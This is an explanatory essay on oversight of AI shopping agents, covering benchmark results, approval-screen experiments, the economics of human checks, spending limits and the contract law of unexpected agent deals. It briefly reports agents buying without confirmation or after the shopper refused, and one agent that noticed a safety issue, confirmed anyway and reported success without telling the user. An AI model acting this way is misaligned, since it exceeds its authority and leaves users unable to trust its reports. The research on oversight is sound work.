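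- In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a fully suitable product in 57.1% of 662 tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 47.0%.
- In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents had to fill a basket within a budget while using coupons. The best of 22 configurations succeeded in 61.2% of 291 tasks.
- In *PAUSE* (2026), leading models were strong at shopping overall but noticeably weaker at handling quantities, vouchers and account balances.

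These failure rates come from demanding tests and don't measure how often users would reject a purchase. Many shoppers would keep a suitable phone even if the agent had missed a coupon. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, have also come out since. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested agents on supply contracts, found that more capable models avoid bad bargains more reliably, so blatant errors like breaking a budget are probably rarer now than in 2025. Unstated preferences remain a harder problem. In *EComAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 met 88% of the requirements in the user's request but only about 70% of those it had to take from the user's profile or find out by asking.

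Approval is also useless if the agent doesn't wait for it. *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined failed shopping runs by Claude 4 Sonnet and found that nearly 80% of the errors at the "buy now" step were purchases the agent made without confirming the details or after the simulated shopper had refused. In *DelegationBench* (2026), newer models acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only failed runs and the second gave the models an explicit policy on when to ask. Still, they suggest that a clear instruction to ask first now works almost every time.

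The approval request may not contain what the user needs to know. In *SEAM* (2026), when researchers asked agents that operate a computer about the pages on which they caused harm, the agents recognised most of those harms. One agent noted a potential safety issue in its reasoning, pressed confirm anyway and reported success without telling the user about the issue. If Mara's agent has doubts about a seller, the approval screen should show those doubts.

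### What makes a check more useful

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of an approval screen. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless but contains the raw invoices. For Mara, the equivalent might be a request to pay €370 with no mention that the phone only works on one network.

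Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions about requests like these, half of which were harmful. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
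| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more relevant information. The effect of the final step, stating the consequence, is less certain. After statistical adjustment, its plausible effect ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to about 4 points more. Stating the consequence also made no difference when the harm depended on several linked steps. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably do worse in daily life, where harmful requests are much rarer than the one in two used in the study.

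None of these studies tested a screen that shows differences from the instruction first. Hossain and colleagues added the original instruction and the log together, so it isn't clear how much the instruction helped by itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. This is a reason to test any such screen by planting errors rather than by asking users whether they like it.

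The evidence is mixed on whether people check better when they get fewer requests. Anthropic's testers checked much less well after dozens of requests, but Yan's participants did no better with ten requests than with eighteen. Fewer requests probably help someone who faces fifty a day. Someone who buys a phone twice a decade is unlikely to suffer from approval fatigue, so a supplier would help them more by improving the request itself.

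**Asking earlier.** *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared one check at the end of a task with checks at chosen points along the way. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54% less time because people could correct a mistake before the agent built on it. The study measured time and preference, so it doesn't establish that people catch more errors this way. Tang's participants similarly wanted to choose from a few good options before the agent settled on one. Mara, for example, could pick from three phones and then confirm the order.

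**The full price and unusual terms.** None of these studies tested a screen that highlights unusual contract terms. There is still a good argument for one, because almost nobody opens a link to the terms, while a line reading "renews every month at €12" is hard to miss. The lounge pass example shows that displaying the price isn't enough by itself. Adding "You did not ask for this" might help, but that is also untested.

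None of the studies made people wait before approving or tested an objection window. In the Hossain experiment, people took longest with the plain log but made fewer mistakes with the clearer and faster screen, so slowing people down isn't valuable in itself. An objection window probably catches fewer bad deals than a request for approval. People approve many things they should refuse even when they have to respond, and with an objection window, the deal also goes through if the user never sees the notice.

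Software can also check a deal before a person sees it. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked suspicious actions by two small models. It cut harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. With each model, four fewer harmless runs finished when the monitor was on. With such a check in place, Mara can focus on questions only she can answer, such as whether she minds a scratched screen.

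### A careless click in contract law and elsewhere

Because contract law goes by outward conduct, Mara's tap on "approve" usually binds her even if she looked at the screen for only two seconds. A rule that requires meaningful human involvement works differently, because it is meant to protect the person the decision affects. Suppose the dealer's software assesses Mara's credit and offers her a high-interest instalment plan, and an employee confirms it without looking. The click can bind the dealer to the plan, but the credit decision may still count as solely automated under the GDPR. In that case, Mara could accept the plan and also demand that a person reconsider the rate.

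A 97% approval rate wouldn't prove that the dealer's reviewers were careless, since the software might usually be right. The dealer would have a stronger defence if it could show what its reviewers saw, how long they spent and how often they changed the outcome. The dealer could also add a few deliberately wrong decisions to their queue, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many the reviewers catch.

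## Choosing when the agent must ask

People miss many bad deals even when an agent asks them to approve each one, and their time costs money. Someone therefore has to decide which deals need a person's approval and what limits apply to the rest. In a firm, the purchasing or finance manager usually decides. For consumers, the agent's supplier decides much of this by choosing which settings to offer.

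A workable procedure starts with a list of the kinds of deal the agent will make. For each kind, the manager estimates how often the agent will get it wrong and what a mistake will cost. The manager then marks the deals that can't be undone and those that require human approval by law or contract, and assigns each kind to per-deal confirmation, an objection window or standing authority. Either mark can override the estimates. If a framework agreement requires a manager's written approval for orders above €50,000, the agent must get that approval however reliable it is.

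### Listing the deals

Consider a hypothetical chain of bicycle repair shops whose agent buys parts and supplies. Its accounts group spending by supplier, but two orders from the same wholesaler can carry very different risks. The shops will eventually use extra inner tubes, while a fork in the wrong size for one customer's old bicycle may sit in a cupboard for years. To decide when the agent must ask, the chain should therefore group purchases by what happens after a mistake.

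Firms can easily overestimate how much they can return. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw covers only consumers, so Mara can return a phone she bought online for herself. If the repair chain buys the same phone for a workshop, it can usually return a working one only if the seller's terms allow it. Some purchases, such as a winning auction bid or a non-refundable flight, are final for almost everyone. An agent can also do irreversible harm before any contract exists, for example by telling a seller the firm's budget, so the list should include such steps too.

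Subscriptions need their own entry, based on the total commitment. A tool that costs €12 a month with a two-year minimum is a €288 purchase, even though the first payment looks trivial.

The law requires human approval for few of the chain's purchases, though some sellers may insist on it or ban agents. For agents that buy for consumers from EU shops, uncertainty about the order-button rule is a reason to have a person confirm each deal.

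The best evidence for the error rate is the agent's record on the same kind of purchase. The chain could have someone inspect every order carefully for a month and count those it would have refused. If 12 out of 400 are wrong, the estimate is 3%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 5%. The chain should measure again when the supplier changes the underlying model.

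The loss from a wrong order is often very different from the price. Returning a €300 tool takes only a few minutes of someone's time if the wholesaler collects it free of charge. But a wrong €15 brake part can make the business miss a customer's appointment and perhaps lose that customer.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the chain's agent makes 400 purchases a month, 3% of them are wrong, and a wrong purchase costs €60 on average. Without checks, the chain can expect 12 mistakes and a loss of €720 a month. A check takes roughly one minute of work by an employee who costs €30 an hour, or €0.50, so checking every purchase costs €200 a month.

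If the checks catch 70% of the mistakes, they prevent €504 of the loss, and the chain is €304 better off after paying for them. If they catch only 20%, they prevent €144 and the chain is €56 worse off. The checks break even if they catch about 28% of the mistakes, which is their €200 cost divided by the €720 loss.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single purchase. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that the purchase is wrong, *d* the share of wrong purchases that the check catches, and *L* the loss if a wrong purchase goes through. On average, a check prevents a loss of *p × d × L*. It pays when that exceeds *c*, so the threshold is:

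*L = c / (p × d)*

At a 70% catch rate, the threshold is €0.50 / (0.03 × 0.7), or about €24. At 20%, it is about €83. These thresholds are amounts of loss, so an approval rule based on price must convert them to prices. If a mistake typically costs half the price, they become about €48 and €167.

The €60 average combines purchases with very different losses. Suppose 300 are routine orders that lose €20 on average when they go wrong, and 100 are special orders for particular bicycles that lose €180 on average. The error rate is 3% for both.

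| | 300 routine orders | 100 special orders | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without checks | €180 | €540 | €720 |
| Cost of checking | €150 | €50 | €200 |
| Net result if checks catch 70% | −€24 | +€328 | +€304 |
| Net result if checks catch 20% | −€114 | +€58 | −€56 |

At either catch rate, checking only the special orders is better than checking every order. With poor checks, checking every order loses €56, while checking only the special orders gains €58.

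The formula shows whether a check is better than none, but not which check is best. An eight-second glance costs about €0.07. If it catches 20% of mistakes, its threshold is only €11, lower than the €24 for a one-minute check that catches 70%. Yet across all 400 purchases, the glance gains about €117 and the longer check gains €304. The chain should compare total gains before settling on a quick approval screen.

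### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that reviewers never refuse a good purchase. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused roughly one harmless request in ten. If the chain's reviewers refused its 388 correct purchases at the same rate, and each refusal cost €5 in delay, these refusals would cost €194 a month. The gain at a 70% catch rate would fall from €304 to €110, and the threshold would roughly double, to €47.

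It also assumes that a check is equally good at catching cheap and expensive mistakes. Reviewers may catch more of the expensive ones if these look odd, such as an order for 500 forks, and fewer if the costly part is in the small print. *d* should cover every mistake that counts towards *p*, including those a reviewer cannot see on the approval screen, such as missing a better offer that the agent never found. The planted errors described earlier are a practical way to measure *d*, provided they resemble the agent's real mistakes.

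Rare large losses are a more serious omission. Suppose one purchase in 10,000 goes wrong and costs €20,000, perhaps because the agent mistakes a price per item for a price per pallet. At 400 purchases a month, that adds an expected €800 a month, more than all the ordinary mistakes together. Such an error would happen about once every two years, so the chain could easily find none in a full year of records. Even a good reviewer might miss it, so a hard spending cap gives much better protection.

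Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. If the agent misreads a wholesaler's pack sizes, it may order twelve times as many gloves as it should every week until someone notices. Catching the first wrong order prevents the later ones, so a check on a new kind of purchase can be worth far more than the formula estimates. The chain could check the first ten orders placed with any new wholesaler and fewer after that.

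Approval also has legal effects. If a manager approved a strange deal, the chain will find it harder to argue later that the agent's action was unexpected. A recorded approval can also help the chain prove what it agreed to. The calculation includes neither effect.

### Confirmation or an objection window

An objection window and per-deal confirmation lead to different results mainly when nobody reads the message, since the deal then goes through under the first but not the second. The chain should therefore compare what it would lose by missing a good deal with what it would lose by making a bad one.

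If the manager is on holiday and doesn't answer a request to approve the yearly renewal of the chain's liability insurance, the policy lapses and the shops trade uninsured. Renewing at a slightly high premium would do much less harm, so the agent should renew if it gets no answer. By contrast, it should wait for approval before ordering a fork for an old bicycle, because the wrong fork would waste money and a day's delay would annoy only one customer.

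If staff read only half of the notices, an objection window on all 400 purchases would gain the chain about €152 a month at a 70% catch rate, half the gain from checking everything. The agent's supplier can improve on this by sending each notice to a named person and by counting only working hours, because a six-hour window that opens at 8 p.m. on Friday otherwise gives the chain almost no protection.

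The chain might end up with these rules:

| Purchase | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inner tubes, gloves, cleaning supplies | Standing authority | Checks cost more than they save |
| Parts for one particular bicycle | Per-deal confirmation | The wholesaler won't take them back |
| Insurance renewal on similar terms | Objection window | A lapse would cost more than a poor renewal |
| Used bicycles at online auctions | Standing authority for one named lot, up to a set bid | Nobody can approve bids in the last seconds |
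| New software subscriptions | Per-deal confirmation | Small payments can hide a long commitment |
| Shop leases | The agent gathers offers and a manager signs | The stakes are high and each lease is different |

The routine orders still need some checking. Inspecting 20 of the 300 after delivery costs about €10 a month and shows whether the error rate has risen enough to justify changing the rules.

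The calculation is simpler for Mara because she buys so little. Suppose her agent has a 5% chance of picking a phone she would reject, which would cost her €100, and she would notice only one bad choice in five. Checking still saves her €1 on average and takes €0.50 worth of her time. For occasional purchases of this size, it is usually worthwhile for the agent to ask, even if she checks badly.

### Limits on standing authority

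Limits on an agent matter more as it is allowed to do more without asking. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes four levels of delegation. At the first, the agent prepares a deal and a person approves it. At the second, the agent carries out routine tasks within a maximum amount or a list of approved services. At the third, it buys or signs under an authority that other parties can verify. At the fourth, it runs a chain of actions across several services, and Rida calls for budgets, lists of permitted actions and a kill-switch to stop the agent at once.

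**Spending caps.** An agent with a €100 limit per purchase can still place five orders of €90, so the chain also needs a monthly cap and ideally one per seller. Each cap should count delivery, tax and the cost of any subscription over its full term. A limit on the payment card doesn't cover purchases on account, so those need a limit in the system that sends the orders.

A list of approved sellers lets the chain read each seller's terms once instead of leaving them to the agent every time. The list should name the company that sells the goods, because approving a large marketplace approves every trader on it, including new ones. The agent should also stop and ask if an approved seller changes its standard terms or its bank details, since a change of bank details is a common sign of fraud.

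**Forbidden terms.** Software can apply a specific rule such as "no automatic renewal" or "no contract longer than 12 months" fairly reliably, but "no unfair terms" is too vague to apply without guessing. If the agent finds a forbidden term, it can look for another seller or ask the user. If it accepts the term anyway, the ban doesn't by itself keep the term out of the contract.

**Expiry.** Standing authority should end on a date or once the agent has done the job. Mara's instruction ran to the end of the month. Without that date, her agent could have bought a second-hand phone in March, after she had found one in a shop. Approvals should expire as well. If the price or terms change after a manager approves an order but before the agent places it, the agent needs a new approval.

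**Suspension.** Some events should stop the agent until a person has reviewed them, such as ten orders in an hour, a price three times the usual level, or two refused purchases in a row. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel offers it has already sent, which sellers may still accept. In English and American law, the buyer can generally withdraw an offer before the seller accepts it. In German law, an offer normally binds the buyer for as long as a reply could reasonably take. The agent's supplier should therefore provide a list of open offers along with the stop button.

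Permanently revoking the agent's authority means cutting off its access to accounts and cards, including access through any copies of passwords or access keys that it passed to other software. The chain should also tell its regular sellers that the authority has ended. When a firm dismisses a human buyer, a seller who hasn't heard about it may still be able to rely on the buyer's apparent authority. A court could treat an agent's familiar account the same way.

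Sellers can't see most of these limits, so they can't respect them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations deal only with registered agents and check each request against the customer's mandate, the authority that the customer gave the agent. The organisation would refuse any request outside the mandate or refer it back to the customer. If the customer withdrew the authority, the agent's digital credential would stop working, so nobody would have to wait for a support team. But this design protects the customer only at organisations that have adopted it.

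Rida thinks a European version could use the digital identity wallet, an official app for proving facts about oneself online. The wallet could hold an attestation that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person, and a shop could check this before accepting an order. How soon this becomes common depends on technical rules and a gradual rollout. Signed payment mandates would similarly limit what the agent may pay.

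For consumers, the starting settings matter because many people never change them. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control*, a set of principles for AI financial products, says users should be able to oversee and override what a product does for them. It also recommends that the most protective privacy settings be on by default, with users opting in feature by feature. The same approach would suit purchases, so that an agent asks before buying anything until Mara allows it to buy, say, printer ink without asking. The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, a 2023 interim report, proposed that users be able to set an assistant's parameters and learn which ones the supplier has preset.

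### Who should choose for consumers

The repair chain can set its own rules and bear the results, but a supplier of consumer agents sets the options for millions of people. Law reformers have proposed limits on that power. The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit body that drafts proposals for European law, followed its interim report with the ELI Model Rules, which its fellows adopted on 15 April 2025. The 25 articles cover the design and supply of digital assistants, the contracts made through them and suppliers' liability, and the duties depend on the size of the business (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

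The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises Article 6 as requiring a supplier to provide either confirmation or objection, or to allow consumers to opt out entirely. Confirmation corresponds to per-deal confirmation, and objection to an objection window. Opting out most likely means that the consumer switches off both safeguards, which leaves the agent with standing authority. The summary's wording could also describe a very different right, to refuse automated contracts altogether.

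Unlike the draft Digital Fairness Act, Article 6 treats objection as an alternative to confirmation. This gives suppliers more freedom and suits deals like the insurance renewal. But a supplier could choose objection for everything and send notices that few people read, leaving consumers with much less control than the rule seems to provide. Article 6 would work better if it required the notice to reach the consumer and leave enough time to respond.

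Other articles support the choice of arrangement. Article 12 deals with suppliers' conflicts of interest, and Article 15 requires suppliers that learn of problematic trading partners to warn users. Such a warning would help Mara if her agent were about to buy from a dealer known for not delivering.

Two speakers at the institute's June 2025 webinar welcomed the Model Rules but raised general criticisms. Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, warned that some provisions might hold back innovation by imposing overly rigid obligations. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, thought some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily. Tang also worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. This concern bears on Article 22, which limits when such behaviour binds the consumer. Finally, Tang doubted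 that the Model Rules depart from agency law, because they call assistants tools but give them features like an agent's.

Article 6 offers several ways to comply, so the charge of rigidity doesn't fit it well. The Commission's own draft Digital Fairness Act is stricter on this point. Staudenmayer's warning applies better to detailed design duties, which could tie suppliers to the products of 2025.

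Busch, who helped write the Model Rules, suggests varying legal requirements with the degree of human involvement. Relatively light rules based on disclosure might be enough when the consumer reviews and confirms each deal, because the consumer has a last chance to catch bad terms or a bad decision. When the agent concludes deals alone within preset limits, stricter design requirements would compensate for the missing check. Busch would also consider mandatory "circuit-breakers", which would make the agent get renewed confirmation for purchases above a certain value or for certain kinds of product.

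The first part of this proposal depends on consumers using their last chance well, and the Hossain experiment suggests that they often won't, especially if the screen shows little. If an "approve" button were enough to qualify for lighter rules, suppliers would have a reason to add one but little reason to make it useful. The lighter rules should therefore apply only if the approval screen shows what the consumer needs to know and, ideally, tests show that it helps people catch mistakes.

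The circuit-breaker is easier to defend, because a fixed value doesn't need to be exact to stop the rare purchase that would empty someone's account. A legislator can't calculate a threshold that suits everyone, since the right figure depends on the agent's error rate, the quality of the check and the share of the price that would be lost in a mistake. Suppliers could let consumers choose a lower figure, while the legal maximum protects those who never open the settings. The law would also have to count linked purchases together, or an agent could stay below the limit by splitting an order.

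Standard contract terms may be ready before most of this becomes law. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project with UNCITRAL to turn the Model Rules and the Model Law into clauses that businesses can use with each other and with consumers. The clauses would cover the supply of an agent and the contracts made through it. They could form a framework agreement between two parties or platform terms that all users accept. The work began in December 2025 and should finish in March 2027, four months later than the Institute first planned.

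A European Commission expert group is separately preparing model terms for AI contracting and guidance on choosing a contracting system, according to Busch, a member of the group. Such terms would appeal to the repair chain mainly because its wholesalers would see its limits. If the framework agreement says that orders above €1,000 need a manager's approval, a wholesaler that ships a €5,000 order without it can hardly claim that it didn't expect the chain to object.

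## Who is bound when the agent makes an unexpected deal

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The user can't escape such a contract merely because nobody approved the order. A stronger objection is that no sensible person would have wanted it, but the shop may have charged its usual prices and had no sign that anything was wrong. The loss has to fall on the user, the shop or the bot's supplier. The law mostly places it on the user by default, with exceptions that depend largely on what the shop knew.

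### Linking the software's act to a person

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, which has the uniform wording, a party can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure identified the sender. UETA's drafters explained that a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which they called a tool. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock figures. The order is attributed to the computer's owner, just as it would be if an employee had typed it.

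The dealer could therefore use Mara's login, card and delivery address to prove that the 3 a.m. order was hers. But under section 9, the effect of an order is a separate question that depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties, so Mara can accept that the order was hers and still dispute what it committed her to.

The federal E-SIGN Act upholds an electronic agent's contract only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the Act doesn't define the phrase and that Congress left the matter to existing common law. This caused little trouble while software did exactly what someone had specified, because its actions matched that person's decisions, but an AI agent can agree to a deal that no person decided to make.

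Article 7 of the Model Law is more detailed. Any procedure that the parties agreed on applies first, whether in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform they both joined. For example, the bicycle repair chain and its wholesaler could agree that any order carrying the chain's digital key counts as the chain's order.

Without such a procedure, Article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and how the trade usually works. Mara's supplier runs the agent on its own servers and controls much more of it than she does. But she started this purchase and receives the phone, so the order is attributed to her even if she doesn't know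 what the agent is doing at each step.

If Mara's agent orders eleven phones, Article 7 attributes the order to her even if she did not expect it. However, the article only identifies the person behind the software's act, and other rules, such as those on mistake, determine the consequences.

### When the counterparty can't rely on the deal

UNCITRAL's starting point is that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 of the Model Law softens this. It is optional, because existing contract law may already deal with unexpected actions and a special rule could interfere with it. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

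1. The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected.

A court would first ask what the user could reasonably have expected when the system acted, not what they actually expected. The type of deal, trade practice and the parties' earlier dealings matter. Information about how the system works may also count, but less if the user couldn't readily understand it. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

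The court would then ask whether the counterparty knew, or a reasonable person would have realised, that something was wrong. If this condition and the previous one are both met, the counterparty loses the benefit of the action, which may leave no contract at all or a contract without one surprising term. Article 8 applies whether the software worked as designed, contained a programming fault or suffered outside interference. It doesn't specify who has to prove what.

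The egg buyer probably could not show that the shop knew or should have known the purchase was unexpected. Even if the buyer could not have expected to pay $31.43, many people pay for small deliveries. But a wholesaler should suspect an error when a repair chain that usually buys two forks orders 500. Article 8 therefore helps mainly with deals that look wrong to the other party.

The parties can also agree on a different rule. A trading platform might provide that all completed trades stand, or that it will reverse obvious errors.

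The European Law Institute (ELI) has proposed more protection for consumers. Its 2022 *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* attribute an automated decision to the system's operator. But according to the institute, Article 22 of the ELI Model Rules restricts when a digital assistant's actions are attributed to a consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

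Article 8 still attributes the order to the user but may stop the counterparty from relying on it, while Article 22 can prevent the order from being attributed to the consumer. The Institute's summary of Article 22 doesn't make the protection depend on what the trader knew. On that reading, the egg buyer could escape the order even though the shop had done nothing wrong, which explains Sophia Tang's worry about fairness to traders. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* does include provisions on suppliers' liability to third parties, so a trader left without a buyer might have a claim against the supplier.

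Kern's *From Code to Consent* gives the example of an AI system that orders parts from a seller in another country. Both countries may accept contracts made by AI, but one may treat an unexpected order as invalid while the other holds the buyer to it. In Germany, the prevailing view is that the AI is the user's tool, so its order binds the user if it looks binding to the seller. A law in the United Arab Emirates gives such technology legal capacity but makes the business owner liable for what it does. A firm that buys abroad should therefore choose the governing law in its framework contract and specify what happens to an order that neither side would have expected.

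### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on an unexpected deal between two programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges and kept the market supplied with offers. B2C2, a trading firm, used software written mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. If this software couldn't find enough prices on the exchange, it offered to sell ether at a default price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

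In April 2017, Quoine's staff changed the exchange's systems but forgot to update its pricing program to match. The program stopped placing new orders, leaving almost none on the market. Quoine's risk software then calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's default price.

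B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. No person on either side knew of the trades as they happened. Quoine discovered them the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, relying on a term of the exchange that made completed orders irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, meaning that one side was mistaken and the other knew it. Singapore's courts had applied this doctrine to online sales in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005). A website had advertised printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six people ordered 1,606 of them. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake. But in the Quoine case, nobody was watching as the programs traded, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

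The majority reasoned that both programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had told them to do. It therefore looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the contracts formed. It asked whether he had set the default price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake.

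The court accepted that B2C2's programmer had set the fallback price to protect the company if the market stopped supplying reliable prices. The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades. They had assumed that the exchange would never trade for them so far from the market price. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

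Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to trading by computers, which don't have the kind of knowledge the traditional test requires. He would have asked how a reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Lord Mance would have allowed the reversal.

The majority's test works for a fixed default price, because someone chose that number for a reason. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the shopping product, and Mara wrote the instruction, but none of them chose the price in a particular deal or knew who would be on the other side. If the court considers only what people knew when they set up the system, it will usually find no relevant knowledge. A party could then keep almost any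 windfall its staff hadn't planned for.

An AI agent may also leave evidence that B2C2's software could not, such as a log entry reading "this price is probably a mistake, so buy quickly". It is unclear whether that entry would count under the majority's approach, because no person wrote or read it. A court following Lord Mance's approach wouldn't need it, since a reasonable trader's reaction would be enough.

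Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Lord Mance's view, because its test is what the counterparty could reasonably be expected to have known. A reasonable trader in B2C2's position would have realised that the customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. But B2C2 could have argued that the parties had agreed otherwise, since the exchange's terms made completed orders irreversible. The outcome might then have depended on whether that term was meant to cover trades caused by a fault in the exchange.

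### Errors that a person can undo

Older rules on electronic contracts address a simpler problem, a person who types the wrong thing. Under Section 10 of UETA (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 10*), an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent can undo the effect of the error if the software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

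Suppose Mara shops for herself and types 11 instead of 1 in the quantity box. The dealer's site takes the order immediately and charges her €4,070. Under section 10, she can cancel if she reports the error promptly and returns the phones unused. If the site had first shown her a page reading "11 phones, €4,070" with a button to go back, she would have had an opportunity to correct the error. She would then lose the section 10 right, even if she had tapped "confirm" without looking, and would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

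UETA's drafters intended this result to encourage businesses to add confirmation screens, because a person dealing with a machine often can't correct an error before the goods ship. The rule makes sense if people read such screens, but Yan's experiment showed that people often approve things they never requested. A confirmation screen therefore catches some errors while making it harder for many careless users to get out of deals they approved by mistake.

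Article 14 of the 2005 UN Convention is similar. A natural person who makes an input error in a message to another party's automated system may withdraw the mistaken part if the system gave them no opportunity to correct it. They must notify the other side as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods or services. The right also belongs to a company on whose behalf the person was acting, which matters because the Convention doesn't cover personal purchases. The typical case is an employee who types an extra zero into a foreign supplier's order form.

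Both rules fit badly if Mara's agent enters 11 by itself, because she made no typing error and the agent isn't an individual or a natural person. UETA's drafters wrote that a mistake by an electronic agent is a system error, which falls under any security procedure the parties agreed on or, if there is none, under the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads section 10 more broadly, suggesting that users may be able to escape an agent's purchase if they had no opportunity to correct an error. The text and the drafters' comment don't support that reading when the agent works for the buyer and makes the error itself, though it would be a sensible rule.

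The broader reading works better if the seller also runs the agent. Suppose Mara sets a target price in a retailer's own shopping assistant and types €400 instead of €40. She has made an error while dealing with the seller's electronic agent, which is what section 10 covers. The retailer can reduce its risk by repeating the target price and asking her to confirm it.

Firms can use another part of section 10, which applies to machine errors as well as human ones. Suppose the repair chain and its wholesaler both agree to run a check that holds any order more than ten times the usual size. The chain runs its check, but a fault between the two systems turns an order for 5 forks into one for 500. If the wholesaler has switched off its own check, which would have caught the error, the chain can avoid the mistaken order. The chain would have a weaker case if its own agent had chosen 500, because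 section 10 deals with errors in transmission between the parties.

### Who should bear the loss

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that people who use AI should answer for the risks it creates, and that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with software. If an AI agent makes a contract for a principal, the principal therefore can't object that they didn't know what it was doing. Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* that doctrines on agency and electronic contracting already attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people.

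This approach protects sellers, who can't see a buyer's private instructions, and it gives users a reason to choose a reliable agent and set firm limits. But it doesn't quite settle whether Mara must pay €460. A principal may have authorised a deal she doesn't know about, but Mara expressly ruled this one out. If she had sent her brother, she could have argued that he had neither actual nor apparent authority. The principle that using software shouldn't reduce her responsibility doesn't justify making her more responsible than she would have been for a deal her brother made.

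**The limits of authority.** Agency law would give Mara that argument. On Rida's reading, European law likewise binds the user only if the agent acts under a mandate enforceable against third parties and the online contracting process was respected, including the chance to review and correct an order. Kolt (2026) explains that people who delegate need protection because the agent often has information they lack. Close supervision, such as watching every step of a phone purchase, would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

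Courts may not apply agency law to software at all. Kolt uses it to analyse the problem, but an earlier version of the article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents at common law. It also quotes Bayern, who argues that agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms", and Chesterman, who thinks it stops being useful just when an AI system's speed and autonomy cause the most trouble.

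Limits based on control could also reward careless users. *Law at the Speed of AI* discusses this danger in tort law (wrongs outside contract). If liability depends on how much control a principal exercises, an operator could avoid it by exercising none. The same would happen in contract law if users could escape any deal that surprised them, since people who give vague instructions are surprised more often. An objective test of what the user could have expected reduces this risk.

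Letting sellers check an agent's limits would prevent many disputes about apparent authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable record of what the user has allowed, which would work like an agreed security procedure. A dealer that received a signed €400 limit could not claim it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to pay more.

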